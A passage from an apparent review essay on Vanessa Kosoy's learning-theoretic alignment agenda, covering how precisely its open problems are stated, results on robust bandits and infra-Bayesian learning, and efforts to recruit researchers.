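Here *U* is a utility function, *M* determines a Solomonoff prior, and the minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π. The supremum picks the highest-scoring interpretation of the policy.

Suppose that π plays some game well, that describing the goal and the prior takes 200 bits, and that no program shorter than 900 bits plays as well. Then π scores at least 700. The contrived goal of behaving exactly as π does takes about as many bits to describe as π itself, so π scores roughly zero or less when interpreted as pursuing that goal.

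Defining the measure lets Kosoy ask definite questions about it. A policy that runs on a machine with *n* internal states scores at most on the order of *n* log *n*. In Direction 17.4, Kosoy asks whether, for infinitely many *n*, some *n*-state policy scores at least in proportion to *n*. In Direction 17.2, she conjectures that if a computable process generates policies at random, their average score is at most the complexity of the process, up to a constant.

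Readers took up questions like these in the comments under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. One proposed a far tighter bound for Direction 17.4, using a short program that tries every machine up to a given size and imitates the best. Kosoy replied that no program could measure the machines' performance exactly, because that performance depends on the uncomputable Solomonoff prior, and the reader conceded the point. Another reader disputed her remark that every computable utility function is continuous. Kosoy had to explain what she meant by "computable" before the reader agreed and wrote out a proof.

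But some of these problems may not be the ones that matter. A third reader argued that ADAM could give a low score to very capable agents. A program that searches through all possible plans for the best way to achieve *U* needs only a few more bits than *U* itself, however well it performs, so subtracting the bits needed for *U* leaves almost nothing. Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said she expected this version of ADAM to be only "a toy model". A realistic version would need a complexity measure that takes computing time into account, preferably one based on a prior that nobody has defined yet. So a proof that settles Direction 17.2 or 17.4 would be about a measure that Kosoy already expects to replace. It's too early to tell whether the proof would carry over to the replacement.

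### Defined objects without a theorem

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options called arms, after the levers on slot machines. In the standard version, each arm pays out from its own fixed distribution. With *A* arms and *N* rounds, the best algorithms have regret on the order of √(*AN*). No algorithm can improve on that rate across all such problems, so a newcomer would know not to look for a better one.

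Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, her master's thesis at the Hebrew University, defined the version now called robust bandits. Each arm *x* has a fixed but unknown credal set *C*(*x*) of outcome distributions, and an adversary picks a distribution from it every round. The benchmark for regret is the most that an agent could guarantee if it knew the credal sets:

regret = *N* · max over *x* of (min over μ in *C*(*x*) of E_μ[reward]) − expected total reward.

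The thesis presents an algorithm for certain natural classes of hypotheses, with an upper bound on its regret and lower bounds for special cases.

Direction 3.3 is to analyse the computational complexity of learning in this setting. The terms are clear, but Kosoy doesn't specify which family of credal sets to consider or how much extra regret is acceptable in exchange for a faster algorithm. A fast algorithm for simple credal sets would be useful, as would a proof that complicated ones are intractable, but neither result would clearly solve the problem.

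Direction 3.2 is to find an infra-Bayesian analogue of the eluder dimension, introduced by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy. The eluder dimension of a class of hypotheses is roughly the length of the longest list of actions in which the results of the earlier actions never determine the result of the next. If rewards depend linearly on *D* features of an action, the results of *D* well-chosen actions determine the results of all the others, so the dimension is about *D* however many actions there are.

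It's less clear what "determine" should mean for credal sets. The adversary could draw from one corner of an arm's credal set for a thousand rounds, and the learner still wouldn't know what else the set contained. Several definitions would make mathematical sense, and a newcomer could only find out which was useful by trying to prove regret bounds with them.

When Kosoy leaves the target open, the obvious version of it can be impossible. In Direction 9 she defines a class of environments in which the agent has to work out the states from its observations. She wants a regret bound that "scales with" the number of states, the number of actions and the diameter, which is the longest expected travel time between two states. Password games in which the agent gets no feedback until the last digit rule out the bound most people would look for, which is a polynomial in these quantities multiplied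 by a factor that grows more slowly than time. About 2*n* states are enough to record how many digits of an *n*-digit binary password the agent has entered and whether they were all correct. The diameter also grows only in proportion to *n*, yet the agent needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts. Kosoy later added a note that password games come up in these environments even when there are few states.

Direction 15.1 is about agents that play against exact copies of themselves. Kosoy calls one of its problems concrete, but solving it means finding "natural" classes of hypotheses that an agent can learn efficiently, and whether a class is "natural" is a matter of judgement.

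This would not bother most academic learning theorists, because much of their research starts from a known bound and a new setting, and part of the job is working out which theorem is true. It is harder for an outsider working alone, who may prove something correct and still need Kosoy to say whether it was the result she wanted.

### Where the definition is missing

Directions 1 and 2 both serve a larger goal that Kosoy lists as a subproblem, the frugal universal prior. Kosoy wants a replacement for AIXI's Solomonoff prior that real computers could work with, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* has a wish list for it:

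1. It gives more probability to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
2. It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an approximately optimal policy is feasible to find.
4. If there are no traps, a feasible algorithm can learn with a good regret bound.

For the last two properties she offers a "possible operationalization", such as a running time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description. She offers none for the second, so while someone could prove that a prior has the other three properties, there is currently no way to prove that it is rich enough.

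Kosoy is looking for a language that can describe large worlds briefly and in a way that makes planning easy. These two goals are hard to meet together. Planning is easy in a world with few states, but 100 objects with two possible states each have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, or about 10³⁰. A short computer program can describe a world like this, but programs in general may use enormous resources or never halt.

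One candidate language, compositional polytope-MDPs, lets a modeller build a bigger world out of smaller ones, either by putting parts that don't interact side by side or by arranging processes in a hierarchy of timescales. Planning in the resulting world takes polynomial time in the length of its description. Another candidate, string machines, comes from category theory, the abstract mathematics of how things compose. The modeller draws a diagram of operations joined by strings, and the diagram specifies a machine. Unrestricted diagrams can describe any computer program, so the difficulty is deciding how much to restrict them. Both candidates come with things to prove, which is why Directions 1.1 and 1.2 count as open-ended, but a regret bound for one of them wouldn't establish that it was the right language.

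Infra-Bayesian logic, Direction 1.3, is less developed. In ordinary logic, a predicate corresponds to the set of things it is true of. In infra-Bayesian logic, it corresponds to an infradistribution, so one language can express both logical and probabilistic claims. Kosoy prefers the higher-order version, which allows statements about predicates as well as objects, because it seems a natural way to describe environments for reinforcement learning. But its semantics, the rules that give each formula a meaning, weren't fully defined in 2023 because of technical difficulties. A first-order version was fully defined but seemed less natural for this purpose. Anyone who wanted to prove theorems about the higher-order logic would first have had to finish defining it.

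Under Direction 2, researchers might discover the right definition of the frugal prior by studying existing deep learning systems, such as transformers. Kosoy finds it plausible that these systems already learn with something like that prior.

Work on exploratory problems can lead to precise ones. While working on frugal languages after 2023, Kosoy arrived at a new learning problem called ambiguous online learning. She describes a setting in which a learner may give several answers at once, and the prediction can count as correct even if only one of them is right. This problem is mathematically definite, but it was not on the 2023 list for researchers to choose.

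### What else an outsider needs

A usable problem needs more than defined terms. Someone considering spending a year on it will also want to know what others have already proved, how hard it is likely to be, and why the answer would matter.

Even when a term has a definition, it is often in another document. Direction 16.2, on rewards that depend on things the agent can't observe, relies on the concept of an instrumental reward function. Kosoy (2019) gave two definitions of this concept, proved them equivalent and derived a regret bound in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a post with an estimated reading time of 38 minutes. Directions 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4 build on robust bandits, but Kosoy described the paper on them as upcoming when the 2023 statement appeared, and her thesis is dated May 2024.

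Kosoy is better at supplying partial results. Many directions begin from a named theorem or paper, so a reader can see what others have done. But the sources can be hard to check. The 2011 proof behind Direction 4.1 uses a theorem credited to an unpublished private communication. Kosoy asked Lattimore for a copy and judged the proof valid, but a newcomer would have to do the same or rely on her judgment.

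She also admits gaps in her survey of earlier work, warning of an "especially high risk" of missing known results in Directions 9 to 12, which belong to classical reinforcement learning theory. Researchers had already studied the environments of Direction 9 under another name, and others had made significant progress on Direction 11 that she did not know about.

Kosoy rarely estimates how hard a problem is or what background it requires. One exception is Direction 4.3, on versions of Solomonoff induction with limited resources, where she suggests that limiting memory may be easier to study than limiting time. For most of the list, a reader can't tell whether a problem would suit a student project or take ten years. Direction 4.1 had been open for about 12 years by 2023, which could mean that it is very difficult or that few people had tried it.

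The reasons for working on each problem are also uneven. MIRI chose topics for its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* that it believed were tractable, uncrowded and focused. Kosoy applies the second criterion when she gives deep learning theory and Direction 11 lower priority because academics already work on them, but she doesn't rank most of the remaining items. The frugal universal prior has perhaps the strongest case for priority, since a realistic version of ADAM would depend on it, yet it is one of the least defined goals in the agenda. Direction 7.2 probably comes closest to meeting all the conditions. It has standard terms, a known hardness result and a clear consequence for later work, and lacks only an estimate of its difficulty.

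### From 2018 to 2023

The 2018 statement was a more informal essay, and its treatment of traps shows how the agenda changed. Kosoy wanted a reasonable assumption about the world that would make learning possible despite traps. She observed that a single person or small group would find it hard to lead all of humanity into a trap, so human history is a little like a series of episodes, one per lifetime, in which one person's disaster doesn't end everyone's chance to learn. When readers questioned this, she explained that making such an assumption rigorous was the subproblem she was presenting, which makes the subproblem exploratory by the standard used above.

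Kosoy had a partial answer the next year. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) announced her regret bound, which allows traps if the agent can occasionally hand a decision to an external advisor.

By 2023 she had split the problem in two. The computational half now had a hardness result, the question about NP-easiness, and a formula for how well an approximate method does. If *V* is expected utility, π₀ is a baseline policy and π* is the Bayes-optimal policy, Direction 7.1 is about the ratio

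(*V*(π) − *V*(π₀)) / (*V*(π*) − *V*(π₀)).

If the baseline earns 10, the optimal policy 20 and a fast method 16, the ratio is 0.6, so the fast method captures 60% of the possible gain. Kosoy doesn't say what ratio to aim for, but the measure is far more definite than anything in the 2018 account of traps. The other half changed less, and she still wrote that it wasn't clear how to talk about learnability or learning rates in a world with traps.

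Some of the old problems became more precise where earlier work had supplied definitions. The agenda also acquired new vague problems as it grew. Infra-Bayesian logic, for example, couldn't have been on the 2018 list because infra-Bayesianism didn't exist yet.

### How far the description fits

Only about a quarter of the agenda's numbered items are precise problem statements in the strict sense. Most of the rest can fairly be called precise by the standards of academic theory, where researchers expect to find the theorem themselves. The frugal universal prior is the least precisely stated, because most of the research is choosing the definition.

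In his introduction to *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Will Petillo says that loosely framed questions about AI let everyone join in but are intractable, because disagreements become clashes of intuition. Kosoy's mathematics prevents this when people disagree about whether a proof is correct, as the exchanges about ADAM show, but it can't settle which definitions are worth proving things about.

Kosoy's own test for that is to start from plausible assumptions, build a theory and see whether it is rich, explains things, connects with other fields and is useful in practice. This is sensible, and mathematicians often judge definitions in a similar way. But applying the test can take years and requires a good idea of what the finished theory is supposed to do. An outsider can settle Direction 7.2 without that knowledge, but would probably need to talk to Kosoy at length before proposing a frugal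 prior she would accept.

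## Which of the stated problems have been solved, and by whom?

The path from problem statement to published theorem is easiest to follow in Direction 3 of the 2023 list, infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. Three works, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, deal with robust bandits and their extensions, and Kosoy is an author of all three. The later two each address a question that earlier work had left open.

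### The game

In a robust bandit problem, the learner knows a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm. An adversary secretly picks one of them, *h*\*, as the true one. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe what then happens in each of *T* rounds:

1. The learner picks an arm *x*.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in the credal set *h*\*(*x*).
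3. Chance produces an outcome *y* from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward *r*(*x*, *y*), a known function of the arm and the outcome.

The value of an arm is the expected reward it guarantees under the true hypothesis, and *V*\* is the value of the best arm. Regret, as before, is *T* · *V*\* minus the learner's expected total reward, so it compares the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but can't foresee what the adversary will do.

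In her thesis, Kosoy illustrates the game with traffic lights. Two roads leave a residential district, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a cross road intersects both. Each day the learner sets how long the lights stay red and green, then sees how many drivers used each road. A hypothesis fixes the expected numbers of drivers on the cross road and of people who go out for the day in total. It doesn't specify how many go to the beach and how many to the cinema, since that might depend on the weather, the films or even the lights.

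Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 people go out on an average day and 60 drivers use the cross road. At a light that is red for *r* minutes and green for *g*, the average driver waits *r*²/(2(*g* + *r*)) minutes. The learner has three settings to choose from. "Even" makes every light red for one minute and green for one. "Leisure first" gives people going out two minutes of green and one of red at both crossings, and the cross road the reverse. "Beach first" does this only at the beach crossing and keeps the cinema crossing even. The total waiting time per day, in minutes, is then:

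| Setting | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Leisure first | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| Beach first | 205 | 280 | 280 |

The reward is minus the waiting time, so *V*\* is −230. A learner that always chooses "even" has a regret of 25 a day. "Beach first" beats the benchmark when everyone goes to the beach, but the adversary can send them all to the cinema, which makes the regret 50 a day. The learner also has to learn the figures 900 and 60. With 400 drivers on the cross road, "even" would be the best setting, at 425 minutes compared with 683 for "leisure first".

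The two standard theories of bandits don't fit this example. Stochastic bandits assume that each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards, which the choice between beach and cinema violates. Adversarial bandits let rewards change from round to round, but with infinitely many arms, the reward must vary smoothly with the arm, and drivers might change their habits abruptly when a red light passes some length. Robust bandits require neither assumption, but their benchmark is weaker than the usual one for adversarial bandits, the best fixed arm in hindsight.

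### The first regret bound

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, extends a family of optimistic methods for ordinary bandits. These methods estimate how good each arm could plausibly be and play the arm with the highest estimate. If the estimate is right, the learner has found a good arm, and if it is wrong, the result narrows that arm's range of plausible values, which can't happen many times before the range is small.

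For robust bandits, Kosoy proved that IUCB has regret of order √*N* over *N* rounds, up to logarithmic factors, when the hypotheses are linear. Linear here means that a credal set contains every distribution whose expected outcome satisfies certain linear equations. The traffic example has two such equations, one for the cross road and one for the total who go out. The bound holds even with infinitely many arms. The rate is about the best possible, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and no algorithm can improve on √*N* for them. If the best arm's guarantee exceeds the next best arm's by a clear margin, regret can sometimes grow only with the logarithm of *N*.

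The bound depends on the geometry of the problem, partly through a parameter *S* that measures how far the solutions of the equations are from only touching the edge of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis confines the expected outcome to a horizontal line across it. The adversary's worst choice is then at one end of the segment inside the disc. If the line is at height 0.5, misjudging its height by 0.005 moves that end sideways by about 0.003. At height 0.99, the same mistake moves it by about 0.04, so a learner that has located the line fairly well can still misjudge the worst case badly. Kosoy's lower bounds show that the dependence on *S* is unavoidable.

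The restriction to equations excludes some natural beliefs, such as "this arm pays at least 0.4 on average", which is an inequality. Kosoy adopted it because it makes an upper bound much easier to prove, and because there are strong negative results for some simple bandits without it. The restriction is also why the learner has to see more than its reward. If the reward were the only outcome, a linear equation would either fix its average, which gives an ordinary bandit, or leave it completely unconstrained. A traffic controller who saw only the total waiting time would have this problem, but one who also sees the counts on each road can learn from them.

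Kosoy wrote the thesis under the learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz, and a version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. It left two large questions for later work: how to extend the framework to reinforcement learning, where a state persists from one decision to the next, and how much computation the learning requires.

### From bandits to reinforcement learning

Appel and Kosoy (2025) made the extension in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Their learner makes a decision, sees an observation and calculates its reward from the two. This setup has the form of a bandit problem, and it includes episodic reinforcement learning because a decision can be a whole policy for an episode and an observation can be everything that happens in it.

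Other researchers had already studied reinforcement learning with sets of transition probabilities. Most of them assumed that each set is a ball around a known type of centre, such as a simulator, and that the learner trains on the centre. Appel and Kosoy drop both assumptions, and their learner gets its data from the world it acts in.

Their main tool is a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. At any time the learner has an estimate of how the environment behaves, and some hypotheses in its class nearly match that estimate. The learner should choose actions that either earn nearly the best possible reward under all of these hypotheses or produce observations that distinguish between them. The coefficient measures how much regret remains when the learner chooses its actions as well as possible.

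With credal sets, the researchers had to change what counts as a look-alike. They define the distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ as

*D*(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of (min over ν in Φ of *D*(μ, ν)).

One hypothesis about a coin might put the probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.5, and another between 0.3 and 0.7. If we measure distance by the difference in the probability of heads, the distance from the narrow set to the wide one is zero, because the wide set contains the narrow one. The distance from the wide set to the narrow one is 0.2. The paper uses the Hellinger distance, but the asymmetry is the same. Data can refute the narrow hypothesis without refuting the wide one, but not the reverse.

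The learner forms its estimates using a method that imitates a prediction market. The resulting upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to determine which hypothesis classes allow regret to grow as a power of *T* smaller than 1.

A guarantee of low regret is also less pessimistic than the worst-case benchmark suggests. Several hypotheses can be true at once, some vaguer than others. Appel and Kosoy point out that an algorithm with low regret on the whole class must eventually do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If everyone in the traffic example always goes to the beach, and the class includes a hypothesis that they do, the learner's wait must approach 205 minutes a day, even though the vaguer hypothesis guarantees only a wait of at most 230.

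They apply the theory to linear robust bandits and to reinforcement learning with *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of *H* steps each. For the bandits, the bound now grows with the dimension *Z* of the class of hypotheses instead of with *Z*². For reinforcement learning, the best previous bound, from research on learning with several agents, was of order *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3), and the new one is of order *H*√(*S*³*AT*). The new bound grows more slowly with *T* but faster with *S*. If we ignore constants and logarithms, it is smaller only when *T* exceeds *S*⁷*A*/*H*⁶. With 5 actions and 10 steps, this threshold is 50 episodes for 10 states and 500 million for 100 states.

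The closest match on the 2023 list is Direction 3.2, the search for an infra-Bayesian analogue of the eluder dimension. The eluder dimension and the decision-estimation coefficient are similar in that each summarises a class of hypotheses in a way that yields a regret bound. But they are different quantities, and someone who read Direction 3.2 literally would still consider it open. The direction was hard to state precisely because it was unclear what observations can establish about a credal set, and the asymmetric distance helps with that question.

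Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret of order √*T* for reinforcement learning of this kind. Such an algorithm exists if the learner can see its opponent's actions, but they consider this assumption unnatural because the opponent stands for whatever the learner can't model.

### A learner that runs in polynomial time

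Direction 3.3 is to determine how hard it is to compute what a learner in this setting should do. Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak, who both work at CORAL, did this for one class of problems and found several related classes where no efficient learner is likely to exist.

They call a learner efficient if each choice takes time polynomial in *T* and the size of the problem's description, and its regret is at most *T*^(1−α) times a polynomial in that size, for some fixed α above zero. If regret only had to grow more slowly than *T*, a learner that needs exponential time could qualify by postponing its calculations until so many rounds had passed that the running time counted as polynomial.

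Kosoy and Pathak solve the class in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and the reward is linear. A hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the arm to the expected outcome. An arm *x* and an outcome *y* can be written as one list, *w* = (1, *x*, *y*). The true equations confine the possible expected values of *w* to a flat subspace, which the learner has to discover. If the learner plays an arm *n* times and averages the outcomes, it gets a point within about 1/√*n* of this subspace.

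Without that noise, each informative average would reveal a new direction of the subspace. With it, the learner can't be certain of any direction, so it keeps its knowledge in an ellipsoid, which begins as a small ball and stretches as evidence arrives. The simpler of the two algorithms in the paper divides the game into blocks of *n* rounds, plays one arm throughout each block, and works as follows:

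1. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome at all for some arm, play that arm.
2. Otherwise, find the worst outcome that the ellipsoid contains for each arm, and play the arm whose worst outcome is best.
3. At the end of the block, average the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it.

This is optimistic because the learner expects only outcomes that its evidence supports, while the adversary may be able to do worse. If it does, the average tends to fall outside the ellipsoid and the learner gains information. If the average stays inside, the reward was about as good as the learner expected. The learner never finds out about parts of the subspace that the adversary doesn't use, but this doesn't reduce its reward.

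Each stretch enlarges the ellipsoid by at least a constant factor, so the number of stretches grows only logarithmically. A block that ends in a stretch can cost up to about *n* in regret. Any other block costs about √*n*, and there are at most *T*/*n* of them. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total is

*n* + *T*/√*n*.

Setting *n* to *T*^(2/3) balances the two terms. With a million rounds, *n* is 10,000 and each term is 10,000.

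Their better algorithm doesn't wait for the end of a fixed block. It scores an arm by

*U*(*x*) = min over *y* of [*r*(*x*, *y*) + λ*p*(*x*, *y*)],

where *p* is the squared distance of (1, *x*, *y*) from the origin, measured on the ellipsoid's scale. Outcomes far outside the ellipsoid still count, but with a penalty. The learner recalculates its average after every round and ends the block as soon as the number of rounds times *p* reaches 1. A very surprising average ends a block after a few rounds, while an unsurprising one lets it continue. The total regret is then about λ log *T* + *T*/λ, which gives a rate of √*T* when λ is √*T*. For a million rounds, √*T* is 1,000, where *T*^(2/3) was 10,000.

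The remaining difficulty is finding the best arm quickly, since this means finding the arm whose minimum over outcomes is largest. Convex duality, which rewrites certain minimisation problems as maximisation problems, turns this into a single maximisation. The resulting problem has a fixed number of quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have, and an algorithm Daniel Bienstock published in 2016 solves problems of this form approximately in polynomial time.

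Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that GPT-6 Astra, given their accumulated notes and observations, improved the bound from *T*^(2/3) to √*T*. They had spent a few months brainstorming with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6, but they proved the *T*^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly themselves. AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix from the researchers' notes, over many rounds of feedback. Lowering an exponent in a fully defined problem is a suitable task for a model because people can check the result. But the model started from months of other people's work, so its success is poor evidence that a stranger could have done the same with the published statement alone.

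### Small changes that make learning hard

Most of the hardness results use the same argument. Suppose someone has an efficient learner and knows the true hypothesis. They can simulate the game, feed the learner the worst outcomes the hypothesis allows, and randomly pick one of the arms it chose. Low regret means this arm is probably close to the best one. So an efficient learner would give an efficient way to plan, and if planning is NP-hard, so is learning.

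| Change to the class that Kosoy and Pathak solve | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball | NP-hard |
| The arms form a simplex instead of a ball | Still efficient, with regret of order √*T* |
| The arms form a general polytope, such as a cube | NP-hard |
| The equations' coefficients on the outcome depend on the arm | NP-hard |

A simplex is the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list, with one corner for each item. When the arms form a simplex, the learner only needs to consider the corners, and an existing algorithm for adversarial bandits is enough. When the outcomes form a simplex, planning is as hard as dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

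That result limits what the efficient algorithm can do, because a simplex is the natural shape whenever an outcome is one of several distinct possibilities. In another of the thesis's examples, a doctor sees each month which of three symptoms a patient has, so there are eight possible outcomes. The traffic example is also outside the solved class, because the lengths of the lights form a box and the waiting time isn't linear in them. The theorem doesn't cover small problems of either kind, though they might still be easy to solve.

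Easy planning doesn't guarantee easy learning either. In one construction, the true hypothesis is a hidden group of *k* points, and each arm is a guess at the group. The value of a guess is the fraction of its pairs that lie in the hidden group. If the hidden group is {1, 2, 3}, the guess {1, 2, 4} is worth 1/3, because one of its three pairs lies in the group. Planning is easy because the best arm is the hidden group itself. But the adversary can take any network and show the learner its list of links in every round. That list is consistent with every group of *k* points that are all linked to one another, so a learner with low regret would have to find such a group, which is NP-hard.

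These results answer a good part of Direction 3.3. The direction doesn't specify which credal sets matter, so nobody can say it is finished. Kosoy and Pathak ask which other classes have efficient learners, and whether their methods would work in Appel and Kosoy's more general setting.

### Questions with several right answers

Kosoy also published *Ambiguous Online Learning* at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). It addresses the prediction problem she arrived at after 2023. *Learning with multiple correct answers*, a 2026 preprint by Alireza Pour, Farnam Mansouri and Shai Ben-David, is closely related. In their framework, a hypothesis gives a set of acceptable labels for each question, and the learner tries to name one label from the set. For a photograph of a spaniel, the set might contain "dog", "pet" and "animal".

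The learner again competes with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not which label the adversary will pick from the set. Kosoy and Pathak observe that robust bandits apply the same idea to choosing actions. They discuss the framework as related work and don't suggest that it grew out of the agenda. Academic learning theorists seem able to reach this kind of question from their own field, although the two groups are connected through Shalev-Shwartz, who wrote a paper on online learning with Ben-David in 2009 and later became Kosoy's thesis adviser.

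### A program that follows the theory

Fourteen members of a research stream run through SPAR, an AI safety mentorship programme, and their mentor, Paul Rapoport, tested infra-Bayesian agents on risky and safe worlds. Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof of concept of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The program stores only the corners of each infradistribution. Its update rule maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners and the belief stays small enough to handle.

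As a check, they gave the program a belief with a single member, which should make it an ordinary Bayesian. Its results exactly matched those of a standard Bayesian agent in four bandit problems.

For the risky and safe worlds, they compared the infra-Bayesian agent with two Bayesian agents. One always took the option with the highest expected reward, and the other used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian agents thought only 1% were, the catastrophe rate was about 65% for both, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. Each choice of the dangerous option adds 9.6 to expected regret, so the median regrets given earlier correspond to one such choice for the infra-Bayesian agent and about 64 for the misled Bayesian agent. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian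 agent had much higher regret but no catastrophes, while the Bayesian agents had a catastrophe rate of 1.5%.

The claim of better worst-case performance also comes from the experiment in which an unknown mechanism picks new payoff probabilities within fixed ranges each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second option, so it can lose at most 0.3 a round compared with the better choice, while a Bayesian agent that has settled on the first can lose 0.5. But the researchers gave their Bayesian agents priors that were certain of one extreme case, and they acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread its probability evenly over the allowed range would also have chosen the second option.

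In Newcomb's problem, the agent consistently chose the best policy given the predictor's accuracy. It had that accuracy and all the payoffs from the start, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment therefore tests the decision rule, but not Kosoy's stronger claim that an agent can learn to do well in such problems through repeated play.

All these problems are stateless, meaning that the agent's choice never changes the situation it faces next. The program also handles only finite sets of outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues note that its regret still grows in proportion to time. In the experiment with ranges, this is partly because they define regret by comparing the agent with someone who knows the true probabilities. The definition used for robust bandits compares the agent with the guaranteed 0.4 a round instead, and by that definition an agent that always takes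 the second option has no regret.

### Who did the work

| Result | Problem on the 2023 list | Authors | Tie to Kosoy | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of order √*N* for linear robust bandits | Setting for Directions 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4 | Kosoy | Herself | Thesis, 2024; *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025 |
| Regret bounds for robust decision making | Closest to Direction 3.2 | Appel and Kosoy | Appel developed infra-Bayesianism with her | COLT, 2025 |
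| Efficient learner and hardness results | Direction 3.3, in part | Kosoy and Pathak | Pathak works at CORAL | Preprint, 2026 |
| Ambiguous online learning | None | Kosoy | Herself | COLT, 2026 |
| Learning with multiple correct answers | None | Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David | None known | Preprint, 2026 |
| Working infra-Bayesian agent | None | Aryal and colleagues | None stated | Workshop at the Reinforcement Learning Conference, 2026 |

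Every result in the table that answers a question from the 2023 list has Kosoy as an author, and her co-authors were already close colleagues. None of these results fits the optimistic view of precision, which predicted that people with no earlier tie to her would solve problems from the written statements. Aryal and colleagues come closest. They cite the 2023 agenda and build on its theory, but they implemented known mathematics under a mentor's guidance and didn't solve any of the open problems.

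Precision also seems to have helped the work get into mainstream venues, COLT and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, because reviewers could judge the theorems without accepting Kosoy's views about alignment. Publication there puts the problems in front of researchers with the right training. None of these papers appeared in such a venue before 2025, so learning theorists have had little time to respond with work of their own.

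Some researchers outside the agenda are using other methods to work on the difficulty that motivates it. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and two colleagues extended the reflective-oracle approach, which aims to give agents that model one another a "grain of truth", meaning that each assigns some probability to how the others actually behave. Kosoy and Pathak count this as progress on a problem that remains open.

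None of the work in the table settles any of the nine problems whose solutions an outsider could check without help. The progress came in Direction 3, where the 2023 statement defined the objects but did not specify which theorems to prove. Kosoy and her colleagues were well placed to choose the theorems, and Kosoy had also written the thesis that the later papers depended on.

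## How many researchers has the agenda recruited, and by what routes?

Kosoy has tried to recruit people to this small group since at least 2022. The table lists her attempts, along with one project under another mentor. The MATS, PIBBSS and SPAR programmes pair newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers for a few months.

| Date | Offer | Known response | Known to have stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
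| March 2022 | A job helping to communicate infra-Bayesianism | Unclear | Nobody |
| April 2022 | A job at ALTER for a mathematician | Unclear | Nobody |
| September 2022 to October 2023 | A $50,000 prize and a possible job | One entry, no award | Nobody |
| Winter 2022 | Mentorship by Kosoy through MATS | At least four pieces of work | One scholar |
| Winter 2023 | Mentorship by Kosoy through MATS | Unclear | Nobody |
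| February 2025 | Two to four places on Kosoy's own programme | "Modest" interest, then cancellation | Nobody |
| Spring 2026 | Mentorship by Paul Rapoport through SPAR | 14 participants | Nobody |
| Summer 2026 | Mentorship by Kosoy through PIBBSS | Unclear | Nobody |

All this has produced very little growth. At the start of 2022 the agenda had two long-term researchers, Kosoy and Appel. It probably had three in 2024, and it has two or three now.

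### Two jobs and a prize

Kosoy's profile on LessWrong, the internet forum where much of the agenda first appeared, lists both of the 2022 job offers. It isn't clear how many people applied for either position, or whether anyone was hired. The March post has 129 points, which measure how much readers liked it, and the April post has 69. These scores are a poor guide to how many people wanted the jobs, since Kosoy's 2024 question about which skincare products are evidence-based has 120 points.

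In September 2022 ALTER, where Kosoy directs AI research, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before 1 October 2023. Contestants could choose among eight topics, including infra-Bayesian logic, learning in environments with traps, and the behaviour of learning agents in large populations. A winning entry needed either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with many natural properties. Kosoy would pick three finalists, and each judge would score each one from 0 to 4. An entry needed at least 12 of a possible 16 points to win.

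Kosoy wanted the prize mainly as a way to hire people. ALTER would consider the winners for research positions but guaranteed nothing. It also promised no mentoring, because it hoped to identify people who could work with little guidance. However, Kosoy expected to comment on well-written proposals, and she and Appel often answered technical questions on a chat server.

The prize tested the optimistic view that precise problem statements attract researchers, since it gave strangers a year to work on the problems and a financial reason to try. ALTER received one submission and judged it not good enough, so nobody won. The outcome became public in a reply to a reader who had asked under the original announcement whether anyone had entered.

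The result counts against the optimistic view, but the prize was a harsh test of it. ALTER's examples of qualifying contributions were some of the agenda's own main results, such as the central theorems of Kosoy's 2019 post on imperceptible rewards and a founding definition of infra-Bayesian physicalism. An outsider therefore had to match the founders' best work with little help, and would earn nothing for coming second. One reader commented that they were "far from good enough" to contribute. Someone with the necessary ability could probably find a salaried research job instead.

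Most of the contest's eight topics would also count as open-ended at best, like most items on the 2023 list. One was to study infra-Bayesian logic "in general", and another was to develop a theory of reinforcement learning with traps. Kosoy published the 2023 list in April, when contestants had a little over five months left. So the single entry is better evidence of how people respond to a demanding prize for broad topics than of how strangers respond to a fully defined problem.

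ALTER also barred anyone it employed or supported from entering the contest. This was fair, since the contest was meant to find new people, but it excluded some who already knew the mathematics.

### Mentorship through MATS

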